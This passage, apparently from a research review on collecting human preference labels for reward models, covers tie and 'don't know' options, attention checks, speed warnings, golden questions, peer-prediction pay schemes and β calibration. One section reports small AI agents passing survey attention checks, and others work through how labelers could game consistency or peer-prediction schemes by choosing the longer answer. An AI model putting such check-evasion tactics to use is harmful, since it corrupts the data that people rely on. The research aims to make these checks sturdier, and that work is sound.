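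A comparison can take less work to evaluate and still involve the same trade-offs. For the two rental contracts, software could show the differing clauses side by side. Labelers might then need minutes instead of an hour, but they would still have to decide how much the roof repairs matter compared with a lower rent. Nobody seems to have tested whether this leads labelers to take fewer shortcuts.

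The software might leave out a clause that matters. Every labeler would then miss it, and their agreement would make their mistaken labels look reliable. A team could check for this by paying a few people to read some of the contracts in full and comparing their choices with everyone else's.

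## Should labelers be allowed to answer "equal" or "don't know"?

Letting labelers decline to choose is another way to make hard comparisons easier. Some interfaces have an "about equal" button, and others let labelers skip a pair. Researchers in reward learning mostly see these options as protection against guessing, but many survey researchers think they encourage people to avoid thinking, and leave "don't know" out of their opinion questions.

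### "Don't know" in surveys

*The Impact of “No Opinion” Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002), which analyzes nine experiments in three household surveys, strongly influenced the survey researchers' practice. Offering a "no opinion" option reduced the number of answers without improving their quality. If the option had mainly helped people who had no opinion, the remaining answers should have been better. People with the least education chose it most often, which fits satisficing theory, although they may also have known less about the issues. People also chose it more often when they could answer in secret, as labelers usually can.

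Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 Americans online whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and showed a random half of them a "don't know" option. That half gave no opinion 15% of the time. The other half could skip questions, but skipped only 10 of 19,240. Labelers may likewise ignore a skip function unless it appears among the answers.

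The experiment also helps to show how people who would choose the option answer without it. If they have opinions and choose it only to avoid work, removing it should leave the split between support and opposition unchanged. If they have no opinion, they will guess, and the split will move toward 50–50. Over all eight policies, the split moved by only about one point, which could be chance, so the result favors Krosnick's view.

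Among people who got at most one of five factual questions about politics right, removing the "don't know" option moved answers on four of the policies 5 to 10 points toward an even split, while well-informed people's answers hardly changed. The largest shift was on the estate tax, where 39% of the poorly informed wanted to keep the tax when they could say "don't know", and about half did when they couldn't. The true shift is probably smaller, because random guessing alone would produce one this large only if about nine in ten of the poorly informed were guessing. On three other policies, their answers didn't move toward an even split.

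A labeling team could run the same test on pairs with known answers, though nobody seems to have tried this. Suppose labelers who have to choose are right 80% of the time, and 15% of their answers become "don't know" when that option is available. Accuracy on the rest will rise to about 85% if all of those answers would have been guesses, but will stay at 80% if the labelers could have judged those pairs as well as the others.

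### Why people choose the middle

An "about equal" button resembles the middle option on a rating scale. When survey researchers add a middle option, more people give a middle answer, but the increase doesn't show why. They may be neutral people who previously had to pick a side, or people with a preference who chose the middle because it was easier.

*Middle alternatives revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014) examined what people mean when they choose a middle answer. Interviewers asked each of 3,113 British adults one of three questions, such as how satisfied they were with the European Commission. They then asked anyone who chose "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied", or the equivalent, what they meant. Depending on the topic, 69% to 84% of these people had no opinion, and only 13% to 26% had an opinion in the middle. The researchers deliberately chose obscure topics, so the share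 without an opinion would probably be lower on familiar ones.

Sturgis and colleagues think embarrassment explains better than laziness why people choose the middle answer when they don't know. People who did this tended to be more interested in politics or science than those who openly said "don't know". A labeler who can't follow a legal argument might click "about equal" to avoid looking incompetent. But the follow-up question can't rule out satisficing, because "I don't really have an opinion" was the first answer on the list and an easy one to give.

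In a second survey of 2,084 people, adding a separate "don't know" option did not draw these people out of the middle. On a question about the European Commission, it raised "don't know" answers by 7 points without reducing middle answers. Wetzelhütter, in *Scale Sensitive Response Behavior*, found the opposite among 1,282 Austrian students. Adding "don't know" reduced middle answers by 7 to 17 points, while adding a middle option barely changed the number of "don't know" answers. The students answered online, so they had no interviewer to impress, and their middle option was a face or a blank instead of words. Labelers work in similar conditions, so a separate "don't know" button may well help them.

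Adding only a tie option may also make answers less reliable. Sturgis and colleagues cite the survey researcher Duane Alwin's finding that three-point scales are less reliable than two-point ones, which Alwin attributed to the ambiguity of the middle option. However, they also cite an experiment in which researchers pressed people who chose the middle option to say which way they leaned, and the extra answers did not make the data more valid.

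### A formula for ties

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that labelers always pick one of the two options. Bıyık and colleagues extend it with a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that a labeler can perceive. If A's reward advantage is Δ and β is 1, then:

P(A) = σ(Δ − δ)

P(B) = σ(−Δ − δ)

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

When δ is 0, ties disappear and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Suppose δ is 1 and A is better by one unit. The labeler picks A with probability σ(0), or 0.50, and B with probability σ(−2), or 0.12. Since e² − 1 is about 6.39, the labeler answers "about equal" with probability 6.39 × 0.50 × 0.12, or about 38%.

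| A's advantage | Picks A | "About equal" | Picks B | Picks B if ties aren't allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 27% |
| 3 | 88% | 10% | 2% | 5% |

With a gap of 1, letting labelers declare a tie cuts wrong answers from 27% to 12%, but also cuts right answers from 73% to 50%. The learner still gains information, because a tie is evidence that the gap is small. The Fisher information about the gap rises from 0.20 to 0.27 per answer. If the learner discards the ties, it falls to 0.18, which is worse than not offering the option.

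Bıyık and colleagues tested the option in simulations with δ set to 1. The option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers, and the robots learned faster with it. It also fixed the flaw in volume removal that gave two identical movements the highest possible score.

However, the simulated labelers followed the formula exactly. They answered "about equal" more often when the gap was small, and never to avoid the effort of looking. The people in the user studies couldn't answer "about equal". The simulations therefore show how much ties help when labelers are diligent, which survey researchers don't dispute.

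Forcing a choice can also make a reward model underestimate the gap between two answers. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) uses the same formula and assumes that labelers who see a tie but have to choose will pick at random. With a δ of 1, a reward model trained on their choices learns a gap of 0.80 when the true gap is 1, and 2.6 when it is 3. When the researchers trained chatbots on data that included ties, the tie formula gave better results than Bradley-Terry. But AI models had labeled those ties, because few datasets contain ties labeled by humans.

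It is also hard to tell afterward which pairs labelers would have called ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu suggest that pairs in Anthropic's public dataset are often ties when reward models score them almost equally. In one such pair, the responses to a request for a running routine are "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" Most people would probably accept that as a tie. In another pair, about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, one response lists themes from the book, while the other talks generally about poverty and homelessness. The reward models gave both the same average score, but a careful labeler could easily prefer the first.

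### When people vote for a draw

Human preference datasets rarely include an "indifferent" answer because it seems to carry no useful information, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). Chatbot Arena is an exception. Visitors to this website ask a question, read answers from two anonymous chatbots, and vote for one or for a draw.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three Arena datasets in which 30–40% of votes were draws. Draws were about 1.4 times as likely on questions that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy, and on highly objective ones. They were hardly more likely when the two chatbots were close in the site's rankings. Ignoring draws when calculating the rankings improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by about 1–3%.

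*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports the opposite, that ties are more common between closely matched chatbots. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for closely matched pairs. The papers may disagree partly because they measured closeness differently. This one used the votes between the two chatbots being compared, while Tang and colleagues used overall ratings. The tie rates are also so far apart that the papers may have counted different answers as ties.

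Tang and colleagues found the most draws on very easy questions, probably because both chatbots got them right. If voters used draws to avoid hard reading, we would expect more draws on hard questions, so this is evidence against satisficing, but it is limited. A hard question can produce an easy comparison, as when one chatbot refuses to answer. Visitors can also leave without voting, while paid labelers have to click something, so the people who least wanted to read two long answers may be missing from the data.

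### What a skip tells the learner

Dropping a skipped pair can be better than training on a guess. In the earlier example, labelers guessed on half the pairs that required checking for accuracy, so the reward model learned a gap of 0.8 instead of 2. If they had skipped those pairs and the engineers had dropped them, the model would have learned the correct gap from half as many labels.

Discarding skipped pairs works only if they are like the rest. Labelers are more likely to skip a pair with a subtle legal error than one with an obvious error, so the remaining data would include few examples of subtle errors. An active learner that learns nothing from a skip may also keep choosing pairs of the same kind. CLARIFY avoids this by using skips to learn which clips people can't tell apart.

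Dropping ties can exaggerate the gap between two options, even when labelers report ties honestly. In the table above, a labeler facing a gap of 1 picks the better option about four times as often as the worse one. A Bradley-Terry model trained only on those choices would learn a gap of 1.43. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes the Davidson model, an alternative from 1970 in which ties leave the ratio between the two choices unchanged. If labelers follow that model, dropping ties doesn't exaggerate the gap.

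Counting a skip as a tie causes a different problem, because it records "I did not check" as "equally good". Suppose one rental contract is better by 3 units, but labelers click "about equal" half the time to avoid reading it. Fitting the tie formula with a δ of 1 will then put the gap at about 1. The estimate would be almost the same if labelers had no tie option and picked at random half the time, so the option here makes skipping easier without protecting the reward model.

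Xing proves that we can't use choices alone to separate how much better an option is from how closely labelers looked, or from a default habit such as favoring a familiar format. More labels of the same kind don't help, so the interface has to collect another kind of data.

### Strength and confidence

Graded scales let labelers express a weak preference without calling a tie. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Collapsing the grades into wins, losses and ties didn't change how the models ranked, but the grades helped labelers feel confident in their answers.

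*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a similar scale to study whether people like chatbots to use personal information about them. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first said "much better", and in 58.6% of those where they had said "slightly better". With so few pairs, the difference could be chance. A change to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, so the 58.6% doesn't mean that people were almost guessing.

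The researchers nevertheless kept only the clear preferences for their reward model, which left 291 of 821 judgments. The model predicted 72.8% of these correctly, but this figure doesn't measure its accuracy on close calls, where engineers might need the model most.

Finer scales have more boundaries between points, and Krosnick and Presser report that people answer less consistently when their view lies near a boundary. On a scale without ties, an indifferent labeler's view falls exactly on the boundary between the two options. A tie button gives that labeler an answer that fits, but it creates new boundaries between "tie" and "slightly better". Adding more points helps only if people can make such fine distinctions.

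A strength scale also can't show how well the labeler checked. One labeler may be certain that a contract is slightly better because its rent is five dollars lower. Another may suspect that one contract is much better but not know which, because they haven't found the clause about repairs. A separate confidence rating could distinguish these cases.

People may overstate their confidence, though. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, 79% of those who answered the estate tax question said they were fairly or extremely sure, yet 38.5% chose "don't know" when it was offered. Offering the option raised average confidence on that question by 0.6 standard deviations. Elkjær and Wlezien count this in favor of the option, but average confidence would rise whenever less confident people stopped answering, whether they lacked an opinion or just didn't want to work one out.

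### Separate answers for separate reasons

A few recent designs split "no preference" into several answers. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), labelers compared answers without knowing which model wrote them. They could choose either answer, "tie", or "both bad / cannot judge", and were told not to force a preference. This separates equally good answers from failed comparisons, but the last option still combines labelers who evaluated both answers and found them wrong with labelers who couldn't evaluate them.

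In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) instead separate "equal" from "incomparable", an answer meant for pairs that involve a trade-off. They point out that researchers usually discard incomparable pairs, even though the answer shows where two goals conflict.

The model gives each of four answers a score and makes its probability proportional to e^score. The scores for the two preferences depend on the total difference between the responses across qualities. "Equal" has a constant score, and the score for "incomparable" rises as the qualities conflict more, with some favoring one response and some the other. The table shows an example with two qualities, accuracy and brevity, where the constant for "equal" is 1, the base score for "incomparable" is 0, and the labeler's sensitivity to conflict is 1.

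| Pair | First answer's advantage (accuracy, brevity) | Prefers first | Prefers second | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical | 0, 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| Trade-off | 3, −3 | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |
| Clearly better | 3, 3 | 84% | 0% | 11% | 4% |

The drawback of an "incomparable" answer is that it shows both qualities matter but not how to balance them. Drago and colleagues' method therefore aims for a range of acceptable behaviors, and someone else has to pick one. They also prove that no model meeting their requirements has a convex training objective, so training can end at a poor solution. Labelers could also answer "incomparable" to avoid difficult decisions that they were capable of making.

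A fuller design might therefore offer four alternatives to a preference:

| Answer | What the labeler means | What engineers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | I checked and found no difference that matters | Train on it as a tie |
| Equally bad | I checked and both fail | Train on it as a tie and write better answers |
| Each is better in a different way | I see a conflict and can't settle it | Ask which quality matters more here |
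| Could not judge | I lack the time or knowledge | Send the pair to someone else |

Nobody seems to have tested such a design on labelers, and it would give them more to read. Every button would have to take equal work, or labelers would soon learn to click the quickest one. A team could also follow Sturgis and colleagues and ask a random sample of labelers who chose "equally good" what they meant. For the two rental contracts, an honest "could not judge" would send the pair to a lawyer, whereas a tie would train the reward model to give roof repairs no weight.

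## Can checks, pay and prompts make labelers try harder?

Clearer questions and extra answer buttons do little when a labeler has no reason to read carefully. Other remedies are meant to give labelers a reason, by catching careless people, asking them to slow down or paying them for good answers. Most of these remedies come from research on people who neglect every question, but a labeler who reads the easy pairs and guesses on the hard ones is more difficult to catch.

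### Attention checks

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it can answer. CloudResearch, a company that recruits people for online studies, calls these questions the most common way to detect inattention and cites a 2009 paper by Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues. In their version, a long paragraph above a question about sports tells people to ignore the question and click on the heading.

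Checks like this seem to identify careful workers more than they make people try harder. The Psychonomic Society's *High quality MTurk data* describes a test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Among workers with good reputations, 97% passed the checks, and their data was equally good whether or not they faced checks. Only 66% of workers with poor reputations passed, and only those who passed gave data of similar quality. The article recommends hiring workers with an approval rating of at least 95% and dropping the checks.

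Checks can also change later answers. David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz reported in 2015 that people who had just answered a trap question did better on a reasoning test, apparently because the question put them on guard. However, a labeler who expects tricks may judge an ordinary chatbot answer more suspiciously than a user would.

Another side effect is that some groups fail more often than others. In 2014, Adam Berinsky and colleagues found that people who pass such checks in political surveys differ in politically relevant ways from those who fail. A team that removes everyone who fails therefore also changes whose preferences the reward model learns.

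These measures don't help much with hard comparisons. A labeler can pass an attention check, such as an instruction to click on a heading, and still give up halfway through reading a rental contract.

### Warnings, promises and delays

A website can also respond as soon as someone answers too fast. Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017) tested this in six experiments in *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*. If people took less than 0.35 seconds per word of a question, too fast for most people to have read it, they saw a message telling them so and asking if they wanted to reconsider. Without the message, 37% to 85% of people answered at least one of seven questions that fast.

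The warning reduced the number of rushed answers by 10% to 24% among people who rushed at least once. A single warning worked about as well as repeated ones, and at most 2.4% of these people abandoned the survey.

But slower answers weren't generally better. One of the experiments used seven arithmetic questions, such as how many people out of 100 would get a disease if the chance is 10%. Of the people who received warnings, 22.6% got at least six right, compared with 22.0% of those who didn't.

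The same experiment asked a random half of the participants to promise at the start that they would read each question carefully. Almost all (99%) agreed, and on average they rushed 2.0 questions instead of 2.4. The table shows how many people got at least six questions right.

| Education | No warning | Warning | No promise | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 8.9% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
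| Some college | 16.0% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 18.8% |
| College degree | 34.3% | 30.9% | 26.8% | 38.8% |

Only the warning's effect on people with some college and the promise's effect on graduates are statistically significant. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the warning helped the middle group because the questions were too hard for the least educated and easy for graduates. That explanation is doubtful because the promise raised the graduates' score by 12 points, so they had room to improve. The warning's effect may be due to chance, since it was significant in only one group out of three (p = 0.04). The evidence for the promise's effect is much stronger, and it suggests that extra effort mainly helps people who are able to use it.

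The two remedies also worked well together. Of the people who had both promised and received warnings, 6.2% later gave identical ratings down a list, compared with about 12% or 13% of those who had only one remedy or neither. But in three other experiments, warnings had no clear effect on this habit.

Eckman and colleagues propose trying speed warnings on labelers, but a warning based on a fixed reading speed would suit comparisons badly. At 0.35 seconds per word, two 300-word answers would take 210 seconds to read. A labeler who spots a disastrous error in the first line could reasonably choose after ten seconds and still get a warning. Two 20-word answers would take only 14 seconds, so a labeler could read both, feel torn between them, and guess without triggering the warning.

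A forced delay removes the incentive to rush. In a 2010 experiment on Mechanical Turk, Adam Kapelner and Dana Chandler made the words of each question fade in one at a time, at about reading speed. People who saw this version were more likely to pass a trap question. This shows they read more of the text, which should help labelers notice details they would otherwise miss. But the delay wouldn't help them decide how much a detail matters, and they can spend it looking at another window.

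### Hidden test pairs

Paying a flat rate per comparison can make the problem worse. At 50 cents per comparison, a labeler who spends one minute on each earns $30 an hour, and one who spends five minutes earns $6. Hard pairs take the longest to judge carefully, so careful work on them costs labelers the most. Hourly pay removes that penalty, but labelers earn the same if they guess.

Many teams mix in test pairs with known answers, and they can pay a bonus for getting these right. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that good test pairs must meet two conditions:

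- They must look like the other pairs, or labelers will work hard only on the tests.
- Their answers must be certain. If careful people split evenly on a pair, neither choice shows whether a labeler thought about it.

To find such pairs, they run an existing reward model over the unlabeled data and take the pairs on which it is most confident.

In one experiment, 90 people from Prolific each judged which of two replies was safer in nine pairs, two of which were tests. Half the participants saw the test pairs in their ordinary form, and the other half saw the same pairs with an added instruction to select a particular reply. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both tests right.

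| Form of the test pairs | Accuracy on other pairs, passed both tests | Accuracy on other pairs, failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary pairs separated accurate labelers from inaccurate ones slightly better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7, but in such a small experiment that difference could easily be chance. The instructions could also make careful labelers look careless. One told people to select a reply that explained how to hurt an ex on social media, so a labeler who compared the replies carefully but missed the instruction would fail.

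Everyone was eligible for the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone work harder. All nine pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment can't show how people behave on hard pairs.

Easy test pairs make a labeler who takes shortcuts mainly on hard pairs look more reliable than they are. Suppose a labeler tosses a coin on 5% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones, and when careful gets every easy pair and 80% of hard pairs right. They will score 97.5% on easy tests but only 68% on hard pairs.

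Two tests are also too few. A labeler who guesses on 30% of all pairs would pass both tests 72% of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using at least a few tens of test pairs. That would estimate accuracy on easy pairs more precisely but still wouldn't measure accuracy on hard ones.

However, some test pairs can be hard. Trade-off pairs rarely have a definite right answer, because careful people weigh the qualities differently. But a pair can have a definite answer and still be hard because it takes a lot of work to evaluate, such as two long contracts that differ only in who pays for roof repairs. Selecting test pairs by a reward model's confidence could miss these, particularly if the model learned from labelers who never read as far as that clause.

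*Users as Annotators* (2025) checks users' effort by having them compare answers from two chatbots, one known to be better than the other. A user who often prefers the weaker chatbot's answers is probably not judging carefully. The method doesn't require certainty about which answer in each pair is better, so it could cover harder pairs. But if the better chatbot also writes longer answers, someone who always picks the longer one will appear to be judging carefully.

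### Paying for consistency

When labelers' tastes differ, even an expert's answer is a poor test of a labeler's work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing each labeler some pairs twice and comparing the two answers.

In their model, a labeler judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin, so η is one minus the satisficing rate s. The chance of getting the same answer twice is:

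P(same answer) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here δ allows for honest changes of mind. A careful labeler contradicts their earlier answer with probability δ/2.

If δ is 0.02, a labeler who is always careful repeats 99% of their answers, and one who is careful 80% of the time repeats 89%. About 50 repeated pairs are enough to tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error in either direction.

Checking labelers against an expert can be far less efficient. If careful people, including the expert, split 70 to 30 on every pair, one of the two labelers would agree with the expert 58% of the time and the other 56.4%, so telling them apart would take roughly 10,000 pairs. Real datasets also contain clearer pairs, but Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that for three of the four datasets they examined, even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 pairs per labeler.

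The company then has to base pay on this measurement. It can't observe η, and being careful is tiring, so labelers choose whatever level of care suits them under the contract. They also dislike risk, so the company has to pay them more if their pay depends partly on luck in the test.

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a contract that pays a fixed bonus if enough of the n repeated pairs match with one that pays in proportion to the share that match. They measure how far each falls short of what the company could achieve if it observed η directly. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under proportional pay, and they prove that no contract can improve on the 1/n rate. Raising n from 25 to 100 would cut the shortfall by about 75% under proportional pay, but only by about 58% under the bonus. The bonus does worse because labelers can ease off until they only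 just pass.

The company also needs to know labelers' attitudes to money and effort well enough to predict how they will respond to the contracts. The support for these contracts comes from proofs and simulations, not from paying real labelers.

For satisficing, the most doubtful assumptions are that labelers are equally careful on every pair and that careless answers are random. Someone who always picks the longer answer makes the same choice when a pair is repeated, and so earns full pay without reading anything. A careful labeler who is torn over trade-off pairs and changes their mind on a quarter of them scores only 75% on those pairs, so the contract would pay them less. Labelers might also recognize a repeated pair and copy their earlier answer.

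Guessing on hard pairs may barely lower a labeler's overall consistency score. If a tenth of the pairs are hard and a labeler guesses on half of these, their consistency falls by about 2.5 points. A team could repeat the hard pairs more often, but honest changes of mind are probably also most common on those pairs.

### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction pays labelers according to how their answers relate to other people's, so it doesn't need known correct answers. Paying labelers just for agreeing would encourage them all to choose the first option. Better schemes pay only for agreement beyond what that habit would produce.

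Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a scheme for comparisons. In simplified form, it works as follows when a labeler compares answers A and B:

1. Another person compares A with a further answer, C, and someone else compares B with C.
2. If the labeler chose A, they earn a dollar if the other person preferred A to C, and lose a dollar if the other comparison favored B over C.
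3. If the labeler chose B, the gains and losses are reversed.

If people prefer A to C 80% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, choosing A earns 20 cents on average and choosing B loses 20 cents. Tossing a coin earns nothing on average.

Chen and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can earn more by answering differently while everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy pays better. The proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C at least as reliably as they hold either of those two preferences.

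Labelers can still earn more under this scheme by all following a visible cue than by answering honestly. Suppose the lengths of three answers, A, B and C, are unrelated to their quality, and labelers judge each pair correctly 80% of the time. If they answer honestly, they earn an average of 12 cents per comparison. If they all choose the longer answer, they average 33 cents, because they gain a dollar whenever C's length falls between the other two, which happens a third of the time, and never lose one. The proof covers only strategies based on each labeler's own judgment of the pair, so it doesn't rule this out.

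Labelers are most tempted to choose by length on hard comparisons. If careful labelers are right only 60% of the time, honest work earns about 1 cent, while choosing by length still earns 33 cents.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that in settings such as students grading each other's work, peer prediction can also lead to equilibria in which nobody does the work needed to judge accurately. They found that comparing some answers with a trusted evaluator's and paying a fixed amount for the rest was simpler than peer prediction and gave stronger incentives with fewer checks.

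Other researchers have tried to relax peer prediction's assumptions. The standard guarantee requires everyone to start with the same beliefs about what answers to expect. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls this unrealistic and proves that a large, diverse group can make it unnecessary, although a large group can still share a preference for long answers. Traditional schemes also assume that people care only about their average score. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) designed a scheme that also works for people who dislike risk, because honesty gives them at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as dishonesty does.

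Spot checks avoid that problem if the evaluator reads carefully, but the bonus has to be larger for pairs that take more work. Say a team checks one answer in ten and pays a bonus if the checked answer is right. If careful reading raises a labeler's chance of being right from 50% to 90%, it raises expected pay by 4% of the bonus (0.1 × 0.4). A $2.50 bonus is enough if the labeler values the effort at 10 cents. For a pair of contracts that takes an hour, which the labeler values at $20, the bonus would have to be $500. If all pairs carried the same modest bonus, a labeler who cared only about money would read the easy pairs and guess on the hard ones.

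### When AI can pass the checks

Attention checks are meant to pass only people who are reading. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) built a mock survey and had AI agents fill it in. The agents ran on three small open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far weaker than the best current models. All three passed the attention checks on the text and image pages in every run, helped by page code that spelled out the available options. All 600 runs took about three hours on one machine.

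People who paste in answers from a chatbot are easier to catch, at least for now. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 people a survey about drones in the summer of 2025. They flagged suspected chatbot users by their copying and pasting or their own admissions, which can produce mistakes in both directions. The main results, which exclude a group that couldn't copy and paste, show how the traditional safeguards fared:

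- **Comprehension questions** still worked. Only 67% of the flagged people answered one correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although chatbots find it easy. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used chatbots for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions.
- **Speed limits** would have missed most of them. The flagged people took a median of about ten minutes and the others about six, though this difference could be chance.
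- **Reputation** was no protection on Mechanical Turk. Everyone had an approval rating above 98%, yet in the standard survey Xu and Malkin flagged 84% of the workers there, compared with 8% on Prolific.

When researchers asked people on Prolific not to use AI, the flagged share fell from 8% to zero, but that is a difference of only four people and could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers blocked copy and paste, which removed one shortcut but gave people no reason to try harder. Suspected chatbot use fell, but 29% of the responses were then worthless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

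Hidden test pairs have a similar weakness. If a team chooses pairs on which an AI reward model is confident, a labeler who asks a chatbot will probably get nearly all of them right and collect the bonus. Test pairs with planted differences that chatbots overlook would expose these labelers, but such pairs will become harder to write as chatbots improve.

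## Can the learner correct for difficulty after the answers are in?

When labelers answer hard comparisons badly, engineers can still change how much weight those answers get in training the reward model. They can lower β for doubtful answers, use response times or reported preference strength to judge how informative a choice is, or send hard pairs to someone else. All of these remedies require identifying the less reliable answers, and engineers usually can't do that from the choices alone.

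### A lower β for hard pairs

In an earlier example, coin tosses on tedious pairs lowered the better output's share of the choices from 73% to 62%, which lowered the learned gap from 1 to 0.47. If the learner set β to 0.47 for those pairs, it would recover the true gap of 1.

To correct for difficulty, the learner needs to know β, but the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on β multiplied by the gap in scores. A 62% preference for one option fits a β of 1 with a gap of 0.47, a β of 0.47 with a gap of 1, and a β of 0.1 with a gap of 4.7 equally well. If β were the same for every pair, a wrong value would hardly matter, because it would rescale all the scores without changing their ranking. But if β falls as pairs get harder, the learner can't distinguish a hard pair with a large gap from an easy pair with a small one.

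Calibration questions solve this by fixing the gap in advance. For example, a team could write two one-page rental contracts that differ only in who pays for roof repairs, and two forty-page contracts that differ in the same way. If labelers pick the better short contract 73% of the time and the better long contract 62% of the time, β for the long contracts is about 0.49 times β for the short ones. This assumes that labelers care equally about the roof in both cases.

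Even a calibrated β only approximates the effect of labelers answering some questions at random. If the true gap between two options were 3, labelers who tossed a coin half the time would pick the better option about 73% of the time, and a learner using a β of 0.47 would estimate the gap at about 2.1.

Lowering β does even less to correct one-sided shortcuts. In the earlier length example, the longer of two equally good answers got 66% of the labels and an undeserved bonus of 0.66. If the learner halves β for those pairs and has no other evidence about length, the bonus doubles to 1.33, because it takes a larger gap to explain the same split. A lower β also gives those pairs less influence, which helps if other labels are sound. If half of the equally good pairs are easy and labelers split evenly on them, halving β on the hard half reduces the bonus, but only from 0.32 to 0.26.

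### Calibrating with a known reward

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested calibration on people steering a dot across a grid of colored tiles. The researchers told each person how many points each color was worth, collected feedback, and found the β that made the feedback most probable. They then used that β to learn a different set of point values.

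Seven people each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons. The demonstrations were hard by design, since the dot moved six times a second and kept sliding if nobody pressed a key. The comparisons were easy because people had unlimited time to compare two paths and could see how long each path spent on each color.

Calibrating β produced significantly better rewards than setting it to 1 when the learner used demonstrations (p = 0.02), but not when it used comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The evidence of a benefit was strongest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). If calibration shows that someone demonstrates badly, the learner can request comparisons instead.

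This suggests that β matters for choosing questions as well as for interpreting answers. But the study calibrated β for each type of feedback, not for each level of difficulty, and it didn't include hard comparisons. The method also requires telling people what to value, so it doesn't help a team that wants to learn what labelers prefer.

In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. Suppose a labeler picks the worse option in a pair with a reward gap of 3. If the learner assumes a β of 0.5, that mistake has an 18% chance under the true reward, so the true reward remains plausible. If the learner assumes a β of 5, the chance is about three in ten million, and the learner all but rules out the true reward. A single β chosen to suit easy pairs will be too high for hard ones, which is the more harmful error.

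In simulations of people with systematic biases, calibration helped when the people were short-sighted but not when they were over-optimistic. It often did much worse than a learner that knew the exact bias.

### Letting an AI judge set β

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every label its own β. An AI judge reads the prompt, both answers and the labeler's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The formula is:

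β = σ(k(θ − D))

Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets a β of 0.05.

The test used questions known to mislead people. In a famous one, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it can't be more probable than the first.

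Horter and colleagues constructed their labels instead of collecting them from people. They paired a correct answer with a biased one for each question and made the labels favor the biased answer at a set rate. They then trained reward models on these labels and used the reward models to train a language model. The table shows how often the language model answered about 2,900 new questions correctly, which was 42.4% of the time before this training.

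| Share of labels favoring the biased answer | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β did no better, and neither did random ones. When most labels are wrong, trusting all of them less still leaves the wrong answer ahead. The judge's β works because it depends on which answer the labeler chose. Three biased labels with a β of 0.05 together affect the scores less than one sound label with a β of 0.95.

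If β depended only on the pair, both choices would get the same β and the learner would still favor the biased majority's choice. Horter and colleagues describe earlier work by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) that ties β to difficulty, estimated from signals such as time spent or from a model's predictions. That approach can compensate for random answers, but not for a shortcut that most labelers share.

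Setting β by the chosen answer comes close to replacing the labeler's opinion with the judge's, so it helps only where the judge is right. Horter and colleagues found that the judge's β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four types on which it was less than 55% accurate.

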